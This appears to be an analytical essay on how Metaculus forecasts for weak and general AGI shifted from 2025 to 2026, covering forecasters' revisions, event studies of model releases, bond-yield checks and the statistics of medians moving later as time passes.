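| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | | |
| 31 August 2025 | | 19 April 2027 (1.6) | |
| Late October 2025 | | 17 October 2027 (2.0) | June 2033 (7.6) |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | |
| 26 February 2026 | | | April 2033 (7.1) |
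| 15 March 2026 | | | September 2032 (6.5) |
| 20 March 2026 | | 11 April 2028 (2.1) | August 2032 (6.4) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | | |
| Mid-May to 26 July 2026 | | 3 September 2027 (1.1–1.3) | 8 November 2030 (4.3–4.5) |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra; OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts (6 October) | | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra; Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | | |
| After 10 November 2026 | | | 15 April 2030 (3.4) |

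The mid-2026 figures come from a Metaculus listing. Copies saved on 26 July and 26 October show the same dates, so the figures are from July at the latest, and the October copy is probably an old page. The listing shows 357 forecasters for the question on superintelligence, and Andrews and Farboodi counted 344 in June, so the figures are most likely from June or July.

### The weeks around GPT-5

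On 18 July, the median forecast on Anthony's weak AGI question was 2 May 2027. A copy of the page saved on 31 August, 24 days after GPT-5's launch, shows a median of 19 April 2027, 13 days earlier. But the 25% date moved 12 days later and the 75% date 27 days later, and the probability of a date after 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%.

GPT-5 didn't bring many new people to the question either. It gained 11 forecasters in those six weeks, or one every four days.

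Given these readings, any effect of GPT-5's release on the median that August must have been small or hidden by something else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal olympiad scores just after the first copy was made, which gave forecasters a reason to choose an earlier date. Disappointment with GPT-5 could then have cancelled the effect of those results, so the readings don't prove that forecasters ignored the release.

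### The move to later dates in autumn 2025

Between the end of August and 30 October, the weak AGI median on Anthony's question moved six months later, to 17 October 2027, and the time remaining until the median date rose from 1.6 years to 2.0.

Confidence in AI was low that autumn. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) recalls that reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped. Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, were too unreliable for most uses. GPT-5 was in line with the existing trend, but the public saw it as a flop. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work.

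After GPT-5, the weak AGI median moved to a later date, but most of the change came at least three weeks after the launch, when forecasters also had other reasons for doubt. Some may have needed time to try the model, as people had with ChatGPT. Metaculus also reworded the weak AGI question at some point before February 2026. If it did so that autumn, the new wording may have caused some of the change.

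GPT-5's effect on the general AI median is harder to judge. The Metaculus median moved more than three years later, from 4 April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in late October, but there seems to be no published reading in between. On the weak AGI question, about half of the year's move to later dates had happened by the end of August. If the general AI median followed a similar course, GPT-5 explains at most part of the change.

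There seems to be no direct reading of either median from the end of 2025. Some secondary pages give October 2027 as the weak AGI median for December, but they are probably repeating the figure from late October 2025. Another figure, April 2028, is undated but matches a Metaculus page from 20 March 2026. Treating both as readings from the same winter would make the six-month difference look like a sudden jump, when the readings are nearly five months apart.

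### Why some forecasters chose later dates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published one of the most detailed revisions in August 2025. Since the start of the year, he had lowered his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case that progress in 2025 would be very fast, and that by summer agents would complete eight-hour software tasks about half the time. METR found that GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of a little over two hours. The length of task agents could handle doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt thought the extra speed might have come from a single jump with o3, after which progress had returned closer to its usual rate.

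He expected a doubling every 170 days from then on. At that rate, agents would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, he thought companies would probably need more than another year to automate all their research engineering and perhaps three to eighteen months more to automate the rest of AI research, which left little time before 2029.

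One reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. That is a fair point about GPT-5, but Greenblatt's argument rested mainly on the trend over the whole year. He accepted that this trend was good evidence against an early end to fast progress, which is partly why his 2033 figure fell by only five points.

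Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also moved their dates later. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures below are approximate because they are based on the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported that month.

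| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo gave his August date after talking with Greenblatt, whose assessment he broadly shared, so the two revisions are not independent evidence. Lifland first revised his forecast in July, before GPT-5, after the group had corrected its forecasting model and a METR trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He revised it again in November because of early results from a new model of AI progress, which the group published in December. Little of Lifland's four-year change therefore seems to be a response to GPT-5.

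Newspapers made Kokotajlo's change look larger than it was. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and others had compared a later median with 2027, the year the project had considered most likely when it published the scenario.

### The medians separate in early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Wiblin calls it the key breakthrough, because programmers found over the following weeks that they could leave it to work alone on substantial projects. Karpathy reversed his view two months after his "slop" remark. Wiblin had been preparing an episode on why people's predicted dates for AGI were getting later, but the mood had changed by the time he released it in January.

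Between late October and 20 March, the Metaculus median for general AI moved about ten months earlier, to August 2032, while the median for weak AGI moved almost six months later, to 11 April 2028. The March figures come from a list of questions saved by Longterm Wiki. Its earlier copies of the general AI page show a median of April 2033 on 26 February, two months earlier than in October, and September 2032 on 15 March.

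The forecast date for weak AGI was now later than 30 October 2027, the date New Savanna recorded nine days after ChatGPT's release. But more than three years had passed since then, so the remaining time had fallen from 4.9 years to 2.1.

Opus 4.5 does not obviously explain either change. In its February review, 80,000 Hours pointed out that the general AI definition does not test whether a system can carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. Long projects were where AI systems had improved that winter. Forecasters may have expected better agents to speed up AI research, and therefore robotics, bringing the general AI date forward. That would have less effect on the weak AGI date, because that question's unmet requirements included the limit on exams in the training data and a formal Turing test. This explanation is a guess, since the readings don't include forecasters' reasons.

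Most of the fall in the general AI median came in the three weeks before 20 March. Several strong models had come out since November, and the readings don't show which mattered most.

Secondary accounts from these weeks differ. *The Five-Year Mirage* (2026), a newsletter dated 19 February, put the general AI median at 2031 and the weak AGI median at about 2027. Metaculus showed April 2033 for general AI a week later, so the newsletter was probably wrong or using another question. The 80,000 Hours review gives 2033, which fits the Metaculus page, and says the median had moved two years later in the past year. The median had moved three years later since the reading of 22 February 2025, but the review's comparison seems to start in January 2025, when the median was still falling after o3.

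### Why the same forecasters moved back

By the spring of 2026, most individual forecasters had begun to move their forecasts earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how the forecasts of 15 individuals and groups, including Metaculus, changed. Only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date over the course of 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. These revisions are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because many of these people read and discuss each other's work, as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had in August.

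In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%, slightly more than he had given before GPT-5. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 beat them again. He wrote that one good model would not have meant much, since some are bound to be better than the trend.

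He had also seen agents finish software projects that would take a person months or years, provided a computer could easily check the work. An agent could write tests and keep improving its program until it passed them. Mistakes mattered less because the tests exposed them. On tasks of this kind that needed no new ideas, Greenblatt had expected agents to handle projects about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the figure seemed to be around 20 times.

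Greenblatt thought this would help AI research less than it might seem, because much of that work needs expensive experiments or good judgement. In his own trials, agents made poor choices about which ideas to pursue and sometimes stopped before finishing. He said his estimates were unstable and had moved back toward later dates in the week before he published.

The AI Futures Project gave similar reasons in April. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

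Both had assumed that the length of tasks agents could handle doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now shortened this to four months, and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the fall by July

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, between the 20 March reading and the mid-2026 listing. Over that interval, the weak AGI median moved seven months earlier and the general AI median moved 21 months earlier. The time remaining until the median date fell by about 40% for weak AGI and by almost a third for general AI, a larger proportional fall than the one after o3.

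Mythos Preview probably contributed, but the median date for general AI had already moved earlier by eight months in the three weeks before 20 March. The window also included OpenAI's announcement in May that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, as well as very fast revenue growth at the leading companies.

In his July episode, Wiblin estimated that the new training run behind Mythos had put AI about three months ahead of its previous trend. That jump alone would justify moving a forecast date about three months earlier. Forecasters who moved their dates by much more must have expected further jumps or been responding to something else as well. One possible reason was Anthropic's report that AI was now speeding up its own research, since that speedup could affect every later model.

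Wiblin moved his dates about a year earlier over the first half of 2026. One reason he didn't move them further was that AI was still bad at messy, open-ended work. In one experiment, an AI system managed a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes failed to order food, and it bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. After two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The Metaculus questions don't test this kind of work, so forecasters who stuck to the criteria had less reason to be as cautious.

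An old inconsistency, in which the forecasts implied that superintelligence would arrive before general AI, had also shrunk by the mid-2026 listing. Forecasters expected superintelligence 28.1 months after weak AGI, down from 42.6 months in March 2023. Adding 28.1 months to the weak AGI median gives January 2030, ten months before the general AI median. In 2023 the same calculation put superintelligence about four years before general AI.

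Part of the remaining gap may come from adding medians. Greenblatt noted that when two waiting times each have a small chance of being very long, the median of their total is longer than the sum of their medians. The date these forecasts imply is therefore probably later than January 2030.

### GPT-6, the mathematics results and the November models

The only reading after July is for the general AI question. A page that was live after 10 November showed a median of 15 April 2030, about seven months earlier than the median in the mid-2026 listing. The time remaining until the median date had fallen by about a fifth.

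OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and posted its mathematics manuscripts between these two readings. There is no reading from the days around either event, so their effects cannot be separated from each other or from the effects of other news that autumn.

AI's progress in mathematics was much greater than the movement in the median might suggest. In September AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, which Todd had given only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The result had yet to be formally validated in late October. By then AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. But neither AGI question requires original mathematics. Wiblin had said in July that he already assumed AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so he would pay more attention to messy, practical tasks. A forecaster who agreed with him could have left their date almost unchanged after the October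 results.

The effect of the November releases on the general AI forecast is unknown. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 may have come out before or after the last reading, and there is no other reading from November or December to compare it with. The weak AGI question seems to have no reading after July, so the effects of GPT-6 Astra, the manuscripts and the November models on its median are also unknown.

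The AI Futures Project's dates changed more clearly that autumn. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they had changed their method. They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assumed that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially.

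In the simple version, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the extra speed (uplift minus 1) at five months. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date around May 2028. A doubling time of four months would move the date to January 2028.

The larger change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR's central estimates were right, AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario had placed five months later.

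All the post's authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

Metaculus listed the post among the key factors on the general AI page, so some forecasters had probably read it by the last reading, when the median was still more than two years later than the group's date. The robot requirement explains some of the gap. The group also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much, but a Metaculus forecaster has to allow for that.

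## Thirty model releases compared statistically

Published readings of the Metaculus medians are often months apart, and few fall close to a release. Metaculus also has a daily series for each question, and three economists have used it to measure how forecasts changed around many releases, with the same method for each. Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasts to sort releases into good and bad news about the speed of progress, in order to test whether bond investors take AI seriously. Björkegren extended their work to "open" models, whose weights anyone can download.

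The evidence that releases moved the general AI median is weak. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi report that the median moved to an earlier date around 17 of 30 releases and to a later date around the other 13, which is close to what chance would produce. In a September 2025 version, they found a clearer response on the weak AGI question, but that version covers only releases from 2023 and 2024.

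### How the event study works

An event study starts with a list of events, chosen by a rule so that researchers can't pick only the cases that fit. For the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi took the major new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The list has 30 dates, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. GPT-4 and Claude 1 share a date. More than half of the 30 fall in 2025.

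For each release date, the analysis compares the general AI median 15 trading days before and after the release. A trading day is a day when American financial markets are open, so the window covers about six weeks. This is long enough to include slow revisions and the effects of early news of a model. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

A window this wide also includes other news. The one around GPT-5 contains the two gold-medal olympiad scores and Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.1.

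The last step compares the releases with randomly chosen dates, because a median that was already moving steadily earlier for unrelated reasons would also move earlier around each release. A researcher draws as many dates at random as there are releases, measures the change around them in the same way, and repeats this thousands of times. If the change around the real releases is more extreme than in nearly all of the draws, chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison assumes that companies don't time their launches to coincide with other events that move the forecast.

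In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi made this comparison for bond yields. They used the forecasts to label each release "faster" if the median moved earlier or "slower" if it moved later, and to test whether larger forecast shifts went with larger changes in yields. In the September 2025 version, they had compared the forecasts themselves with random dates.

### Seventeen earlier, thirteen later

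As a rough comparison with chance, if the median were equally likely to move earlier or later around each release, it would move earlier around at least 17 of 30 releases about 29% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to the three periods for which Andrews and Farboodi give separate counts.

| Period | Release dates | Median moved earlier | Median moved later | Chance that a fair coin gives at least as many "earlier" results |
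|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to December 2023 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 23% |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 77% |
| 2025 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 40% |
| Whole period | 30 | 17 | 13 | 29% |

None of these results would be surprising if releases had no effect. The median would have had to move earlier around at least 20 of the 30 dates for the probability of getting such a result by chance to be below 5%.

But 30 releases are too few to rule out a modest effect. Even if the median had a 60% chance of moving earlier after each release, it would do so after 20 or more of the 30 less than a third of the time. The result is therefore compatible with no effect, and also with a modest one that the test would usually miss.

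The coin comparison also treats each release as a separate toss, which overstates how much independent data there is. Thirty windows of 30 trading days add up to 900 days, but the period from the start of the first window to the end of the last has only about 790 trading days, so many days count more than once. At most 13 releases can be chosen so that none of their windows overlap.

The windows overlap most in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. These three windows cover almost the same six weeks, so a single move in the median could easily produce three identical results. Such repeated results make lopsided counts more likely even if releases have no effect. If the 30 windows held only as much information as 13 independent ones, the chance of 17 or more would rise from 29% to roughly 36%.

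Andrews and Farboodi correct for overlap when they analyse bond yields, using a regression that lets several releases contribute to the change on one day. They don't use this regression for the forecast labels, which come from subtracting one median from another.

Overlap also makes it harder to find ordinary dates for comparison. From about 8 January to the end of 2025, nearly every day falls inside at least one window, except for about ten days around the start of September, so a date drawn at random from 2025 would nearly always be within three weeks of a major release. If every new model moved the median a little, the random dates would show much of the same movement, and the releases would not stand out.

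### What the count leaves out

Counting only the direction of each shift gives a one-day shift the same weight as a two-year shift. In 2025, the median moved earlier around nine of the 16 releases, but overall it moved more than three years later between February and late October. Because the windows cover nearly all of those months, most of that change probably happened inside them. So some of the moves to later dates were probably much larger than the typical move to an earlier one.

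Several of the nine "earlier" results may also reflect the same event. The windows around Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, released on 30 and 31 January 2025, both run from about 8 January to just after 20 February. The general AI median was falling that winter after the o3 announcement, which may be why both releases were labelled "faster". Three more releases followed in the second half of February, and their windows partly overlap this period.

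The labels depend on the calendar date of the median, not on the time remaining until that date. If the time remaining had stayed constant, as it roughly did for the general AI median from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, the median would have moved six weeks later in each window, and every release would have been labeled "slower". Some of the 13 "slower" releases might therefore change label if measured by time remaining, but nobody can say how many without the size of each shift.

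The same drift makes the fair coin a poor standard for 2024. If the median was moving later on most ordinary days, three moves to an earlier date out of seven might be more than expected. In the months after ChatGPT, the median was falling so quickly that most windows would show an earlier date whether or not they contained a release, so the five "earlier" results out of seven in the first period are weaker evidence that releases moved the forecast.

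### What happened to the human-parity forecast

Andrews and Farboodi also looked at how the human-parity forecast changed around the same 30 dates. They wanted to know whether the releases labelled "slower" were bad news about AI overall or only about the tasks in the general AI question.

| General AI median | Releases | Human-parity forecast rose | Fell | Did not change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
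| Moved earlier | 17 | 7 | 1 | 9 | +1.3 percentage points |
| Moved later | 13 | 3 | 1 | 9 | +0.5 percentage points |

The chance of parity before 2040 rose on average in both groups. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that even the "slower" releases were on average good news for this broader question, though less so than the others. For example, a forecaster could without contradiction become more confident that a machine will match graduate students in an exam while expecting a longer wait for a robot that can assemble a model car.

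Most of the "no change" results probably occurred because the forecast had been above 95% since the autumn of 2023 and had little room to rise. Andrews and Farboodi say that the releases of 2022 and 2023 account for nearly all of the average rises.

This also makes the gap between 1.3 and 0.5 points look larger than it is. The 17 "faster" releases average 1.3 points, a total of about 22, and the 13 "slower" releases average 0.5, a total of 6.5. Only seven releases came before 2024, five "faster" and two "slower". If all of the rise came from those seven, the averages would be about 4.4 points per "faster" release and 3.3 per "slower" one. Much of the difference between the original averages would then come from the "slower" group having a higher share of releases from the years when the forecast could no longer move.

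The human-parity results suggest that a later median date for general AI can coincide with more confidence in AI, but the evidence comes largely from two releases. The results don't show that "faster" releases were much better news than "slower" ones.

### A clearer response on the weak AGI question

The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers a shorter period but includes both AGI questions. Its list has 17 release dates from 2023 and 2024, so it excludes ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. The list includes models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the later version leaves out of its main list.

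For the forecasts, Andrews and Farboodi used a window of 15 calendar days on either side of each release. They tracked the median of the pooled curve and the dates by which it gave a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI. For each of these three points, they took the median change across releases, so that one unusual release could not dominate, and compared it with the median change around randomly drawn dates.

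On the weak AGI question, all three dates typically moved earlier. The shifts in the 25% date and the median were statistically significant, meaning that randomly chosen dates rarely produced shifts as large. The shift in the 75% date was borderline. On the general AI question, there was no clear change. If anything, the dates moved later, but mostly by no more than chance could explain.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that forecasters learned something about weak AGI from these models but thought general AI would need more fundamental progress. This explanation fits the two questions' different criteria.

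The weak AGI result is the best statistical evidence that releases moved either median, because the comparison with random dates accounts for steady drift. But Andrews and Farboodi call the evidence suggestive, and they examined three dates on each of two curves, so any of the six results could look notable by chance. The list of releases is also short.

Another difficulty is that the 25% date moved well before the models came out. Forecasters may have reacted to the releases early, after hearing rumours or seeing demonstrations. Or companies may have tended to release models soon after other encouraging news about AI. Comparing with random dates can't separate these explanations, because it assumes that release timing is unrelated to such news.

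The two versions differ slightly on general AI. In the September 2025 version, the typical change around a release was unclear or slightly towards later dates. In the July 2026 version's counts for November 2022 to December 2024, the median moved earlier eight times and later six times. The July version uses longer windows, adds ChatGPT, drops DeepSeek and changes the dates of several models. If those choices can change the direction of the typical shift, the shift must be small compared with the ordinary movement of the median.

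The July 2026 version doesn't repeat the test on the weak AGI question, so we don't know whether the response continued in 2025. The readings before and after GPT-5 show little sign of it, but GPT-5 is only one release.

Björkegren, summarising the 2025 result, writes that forecasts of "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" moved to earlier dates around the releases, but this was true only of the weak AGI question. Readers who take the summary to be about general AI will get the opposite impression from what Andrews and Farboodi reported.

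### Open and closed models

In January 2026, Björkegren compared 47 releases from November 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open models, whose weights the developers published, and 24 closed. He added the open models of Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral, and the ones Google and OpenAI released alongside their closed models. He measured the median forecast for general AI 15 business days before and after each release, and found that it shifted similarly around open and closed releases.

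This is a little surprising, because the open models' Arena scores were usually further behind those of the best model available at the time of release. If forecasters revised according to how capable each new model was, they should have shifted their forecasts less around open models.

One possible explanation is that forecasters also care about how widely a technology has spread, which was much of the news about DeepSeek's R1. But overlapping windows probably explain at least part of the similarity. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so almost the same six weeks count toward both groups. Meta's open Llama 3.3 came out the day after the full o1, and Mistral's open Mixtral came out five days after Gemini 1.0.

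On average, each trading day in the period lies in about two of the 47 windows. Because the windows share so many days, the two groups would look alike even if only one kind of release moved the forecast. Björkegren uses a regression to deal with this problem in bond yields, but he compares the forecasts using only the difference between two medians.

### How the choice of dates affects the result

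The studies don't agree on when some of the most important models came out.

| | Andrews and Farboodi, September 2025 | Björkegren, January 2026 | Andrews and Farboodi, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 17 dates, 2023 to 2024 | 47 models, November 2022 to August 2025 | 30 dates, November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Questions used | Weak AGI, general AI | General AI | General AI, human parity |
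| Forecast window on each side | 15 calendar days | 15 business days | 15 trading days |
| Date for o1 | 5 December 2024 (full model) | 5 December 2024 (full model) | 12 September 2024 (preview) |
| Date for Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 (Flash) |
| Date for o3 | Outside the period | 16 April 2025 | 31 January 2025 (o3-mini) |

Either the preview or the full release is a defensible date for o1. The preview first showed the public how a reasoning model worked, but the full version was stronger. In their first draft, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi reran the bond analysis without o1 and got similar results, with somewhat larger falls in yields. They don't report rerunning the forecast analysis without it.

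The treatment of o3 matters more, because none of the lists includes 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model and its test scores, even though the general AI median fell by 21 months over the following two months. In the July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi, the window around o1-preview closes in early October 2024, and the next one doesn't open until about 8 January 2025. The study therefore leaves out any revisions forecasters made in the first two and a half weeks after the announcement, and counts any they made later in January or in February towards Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini.

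The announcement of o3 falls inside four of the windows in Björkegren's list, those around the full o1, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3. Three of these models came from OpenAI's competitors. Two of the four are open and two are closed. A response to the announcement would therefore be counted as a response to all four releases, and the window around o3's own release in April would miss it.

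A similar problem occurs at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which Wiblin considers the key breakthrough of that winter, is missing from the July 2026 list. It came out on 24 November, inside the windows around GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so any early response to it would count towards those four models.

These problems would be easier to judge if readers could see the individual shifts. Andrews and Farboodi give the number of releases in each group but don't say which releases are in which group. Björkegren shows the shifts in a chart, without a table of values. Readers can't learn from either text how far the median moved around GPT-4 or GPT-5, or whether a few large changes matter more than all the others combined.

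### A check against bond yields

Bond yields, the annual returns investors get on bonds, can help check whether the forecast shifts carry any information. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government yields fell around the releases labelled "faster" but showed no significant change around the "slower" ones. Long-term yields also tended to fall more when the median forecast moved further towards an earlier date, although this link was significant only in the shorter of the two time windows they tried. These results would be unlikely if the forecast shifts were pure noise, but they don't show that the releases caused the shifts. The reason for the fall in yields is disputed. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that growth from AI would make government debt safer. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases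 that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later, so the bond evidence depends partly on which models are on the list.

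## Why the medians flattened or moved later

Both medians fell quickly between spring 2022 and spring 2023. They then stood still or moved later for long stretches, while AI kept improving. Forecasters and their critics have offered several explanations. More than one can be true, but they imply different patterns in the medians, so the readings can help to tell them apart.

### The passage of time

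The simplest explanation is that time passed without AGI. Each day that passes rules out one possible arrival date, and forecasters have to move the probability they gave that date to later ones, whatever they think of any AI model.

Let S(t) be the chance, judged at the start, that AGI has still not arrived after t years. The starting median is the time m at which S(m) = 1/2. If t years pass and nothing arrives, only the remaining S(t) of the curve is still possible. The new median m′ cuts that remainder in half:

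S(m′) = S(t)/2

How far the median moves depends on how the yearly chance of arrival changes over time. Suppose it is constant at about 8%, which puts the median 8.5 years away. After 20 months, S(t), the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, is 0.87. If AGI has not arrived by then, the new median is where S(t) falls to half of that, 0.44. This happens 10.2 years from the start, which is again 8.5 years away. So with a constant yearly chance, the median date moves one year later for every year that passes without AGI.

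If the yearly chance rises, the median date moves less. If the chance starts near zero and rises in a straight line, the new median is √(m² + t²), which is only about two months later after the same 20 months. Engineers use the same mathematics to predict how long machine parts will last. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) includes the standard result that average remaining life shrinks when the failure rate rises. The median remaining life also shrinks.

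The general AI median was October 2031 in spring or early summer 2023 and, according to Andrews and Farboodi, August 2033 at the end of 2024. Each date was about 8.5 years away at the time. On these figures, the median moved 22 months later in 17 to 21 months, about what would be expected if the chance of general AI arriving each year were constant, so forecasters needed no bad news about AI to choose the later date. The saved Metaculus page from 22 December 2024 instead shows January 2032, only three months later than the 2023 median, which is close to what would be expected if the yearly chance rose steadily. Both dates are consistent with good and bad news roughly cancelling out.

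Forecasters using a lazy rule of thumb would produce the same pattern. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, in which people put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though they note that this finding comes from a small set of old predictions. The Metaculus record as a whole doesn't fit it well, because the forecast time remaining until general AI fell from about 35 years to 3.4. But the bias could have affected the forecasts for a year or two at a time.

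The yearly chance of AGI can also fall when a forecaster isn't sure which rate is right, and the median date then moves later by more than a year per year. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be close, with a 13% chance each year, or far off, with a 3.4% chance each year. Their median is 9.3 years away. After two years without AGI, the probability they give to the "close" view falls to 45%, and their median is 12.1 years from the original starting date, 2.8 years later than before. *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) cites a 1963 proof by Frank Proschan that any mixture of constant rates has a falling rate overall.

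Forecasters can also update more directly on the fact that AGI has not arrived. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a method in which a forecaster starts with a chance of success in the first year of AI research and lowers it after every year of failure, perhaps counting from 1956. In the simplest version, with one "virtual success" (a number that controls how fast the estimate changes), the median date moves two years later for each year that passes without AGI. Few Metaculus users probably rely on this method alone, since it ignores all evidence of progress.

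In the published curves, the yearly chance of AGI arriving, if it has not already, falls over time. On Metaculus' general AI curve of 22 February 2025, that chance works out at about 16% until October 2026, 11% from then until April 2030, and 8% from then until April 2038. We can therefore estimate where the medians would have gone if forecasters had learned only that AGI had not arrived.

| Question | Date | Median if only time had passed | Actual median |
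|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 31 August 2025 | July 2027 | April 2027 |
| Weak AGI | 30 October 2025 | September 2027 | October 2027 |
| Weak AGI | 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | April 2028 |
| Weak AGI | June 2026 (approximate) | August 2028 | September 2027 |
| General AI | Late October 2025 | August 2031 | June 2033 |
| General AI | 26 February 2026 | April 2032 | April 2033 |
| General AI | November 2026 | September 2033 | April 2030 |

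The weak AGI estimates start from the 18 July 2025 curve, and the general AI estimates start from the 22 February 2025 curve. Both assume a constant yearly chance between the published points. The weak AGI estimates keep 13% of the probability on dates that had already passed, which was the share in December 2023. Without that 13%, the October estimate would be about five months later still, and the March estimate about seven. No such share is available for general AI, so those estimates put no probability on past dates.

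The passage of time alone could account for the weak AGI median's whole move to later dates between July 2025 and March 2026. The method is too rough to expect so close a match with the March median, but the result is still surprising, because many people were disappointed with AI that autumn, which seems the obvious explanation for the move. In August the median was earlier than the estimate based on the passage of time, either because July's mathematics results had offset that effect or because many forecasters hadn't yet updated their forecasts.

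The passage of time alone explains less of the change in the general AI median. In October 2025 the median was 22 months later than the estimate, so forecasters must also have become more pessimistic, unless a change in the question's wording or in who was forecasting had a large effect. By November 2026 the median was more than three years earlier than the estimate.

The estimates in the table treat all the forecasters as one person, but Metaculus combines separate curves and does not reduce the weight of people whose early dates have passed. If one forecaster is certain of the 13% rate and another is certain of the 3.4% rate, their combined median is also 9.3 years away. But if each redraws their own curve after two years, the combined date moves by only two years, instead of the 2.8 calculated for a single forecaster. The estimates are therefore probably too late, which strengthens the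 case that something besides the passage of time moved the general AI median in 2025.

The early and late ends of the weak AGI forecast also moved in opposite directions. On 31 August 2025, forecasters on Anthony's question gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026. By the mid-2026 Metaculus listing, the 25% date had moved more than eight months later, to 23 September 2026, while the 75% date had moved seven months earlier, to 1 November 2029. The 25% date moved later because time had passed, and leaving it in January would have implied a more than 25% chance that weak AGI already existed. Meanwhile, forecasters had become more confident that weak AGI would arrive this decade.

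### The probability for a fixed year

The median date should usually move later as time passes without AGI, so a later median doesn't mean the forecasts were inconsistent. The probability of AGI by a fixed year is a better test, because a consistent forecaster should not expect it to rise or fall on average, as Yudkowsky assumed in his 2022 complaint.

In the constant-chance example, a forecaster in May 2023 whose median is 8.5 years away gives AGI a 74% chance of arriving before 2040. There is a 13% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2024, which would raise this figure to 100%, and an 87% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the figure to 71%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 74%. The forecaster therefore can't expect the probability of AGI before 2040 to rise or fall on average, even though the median date will almost certainly be later.

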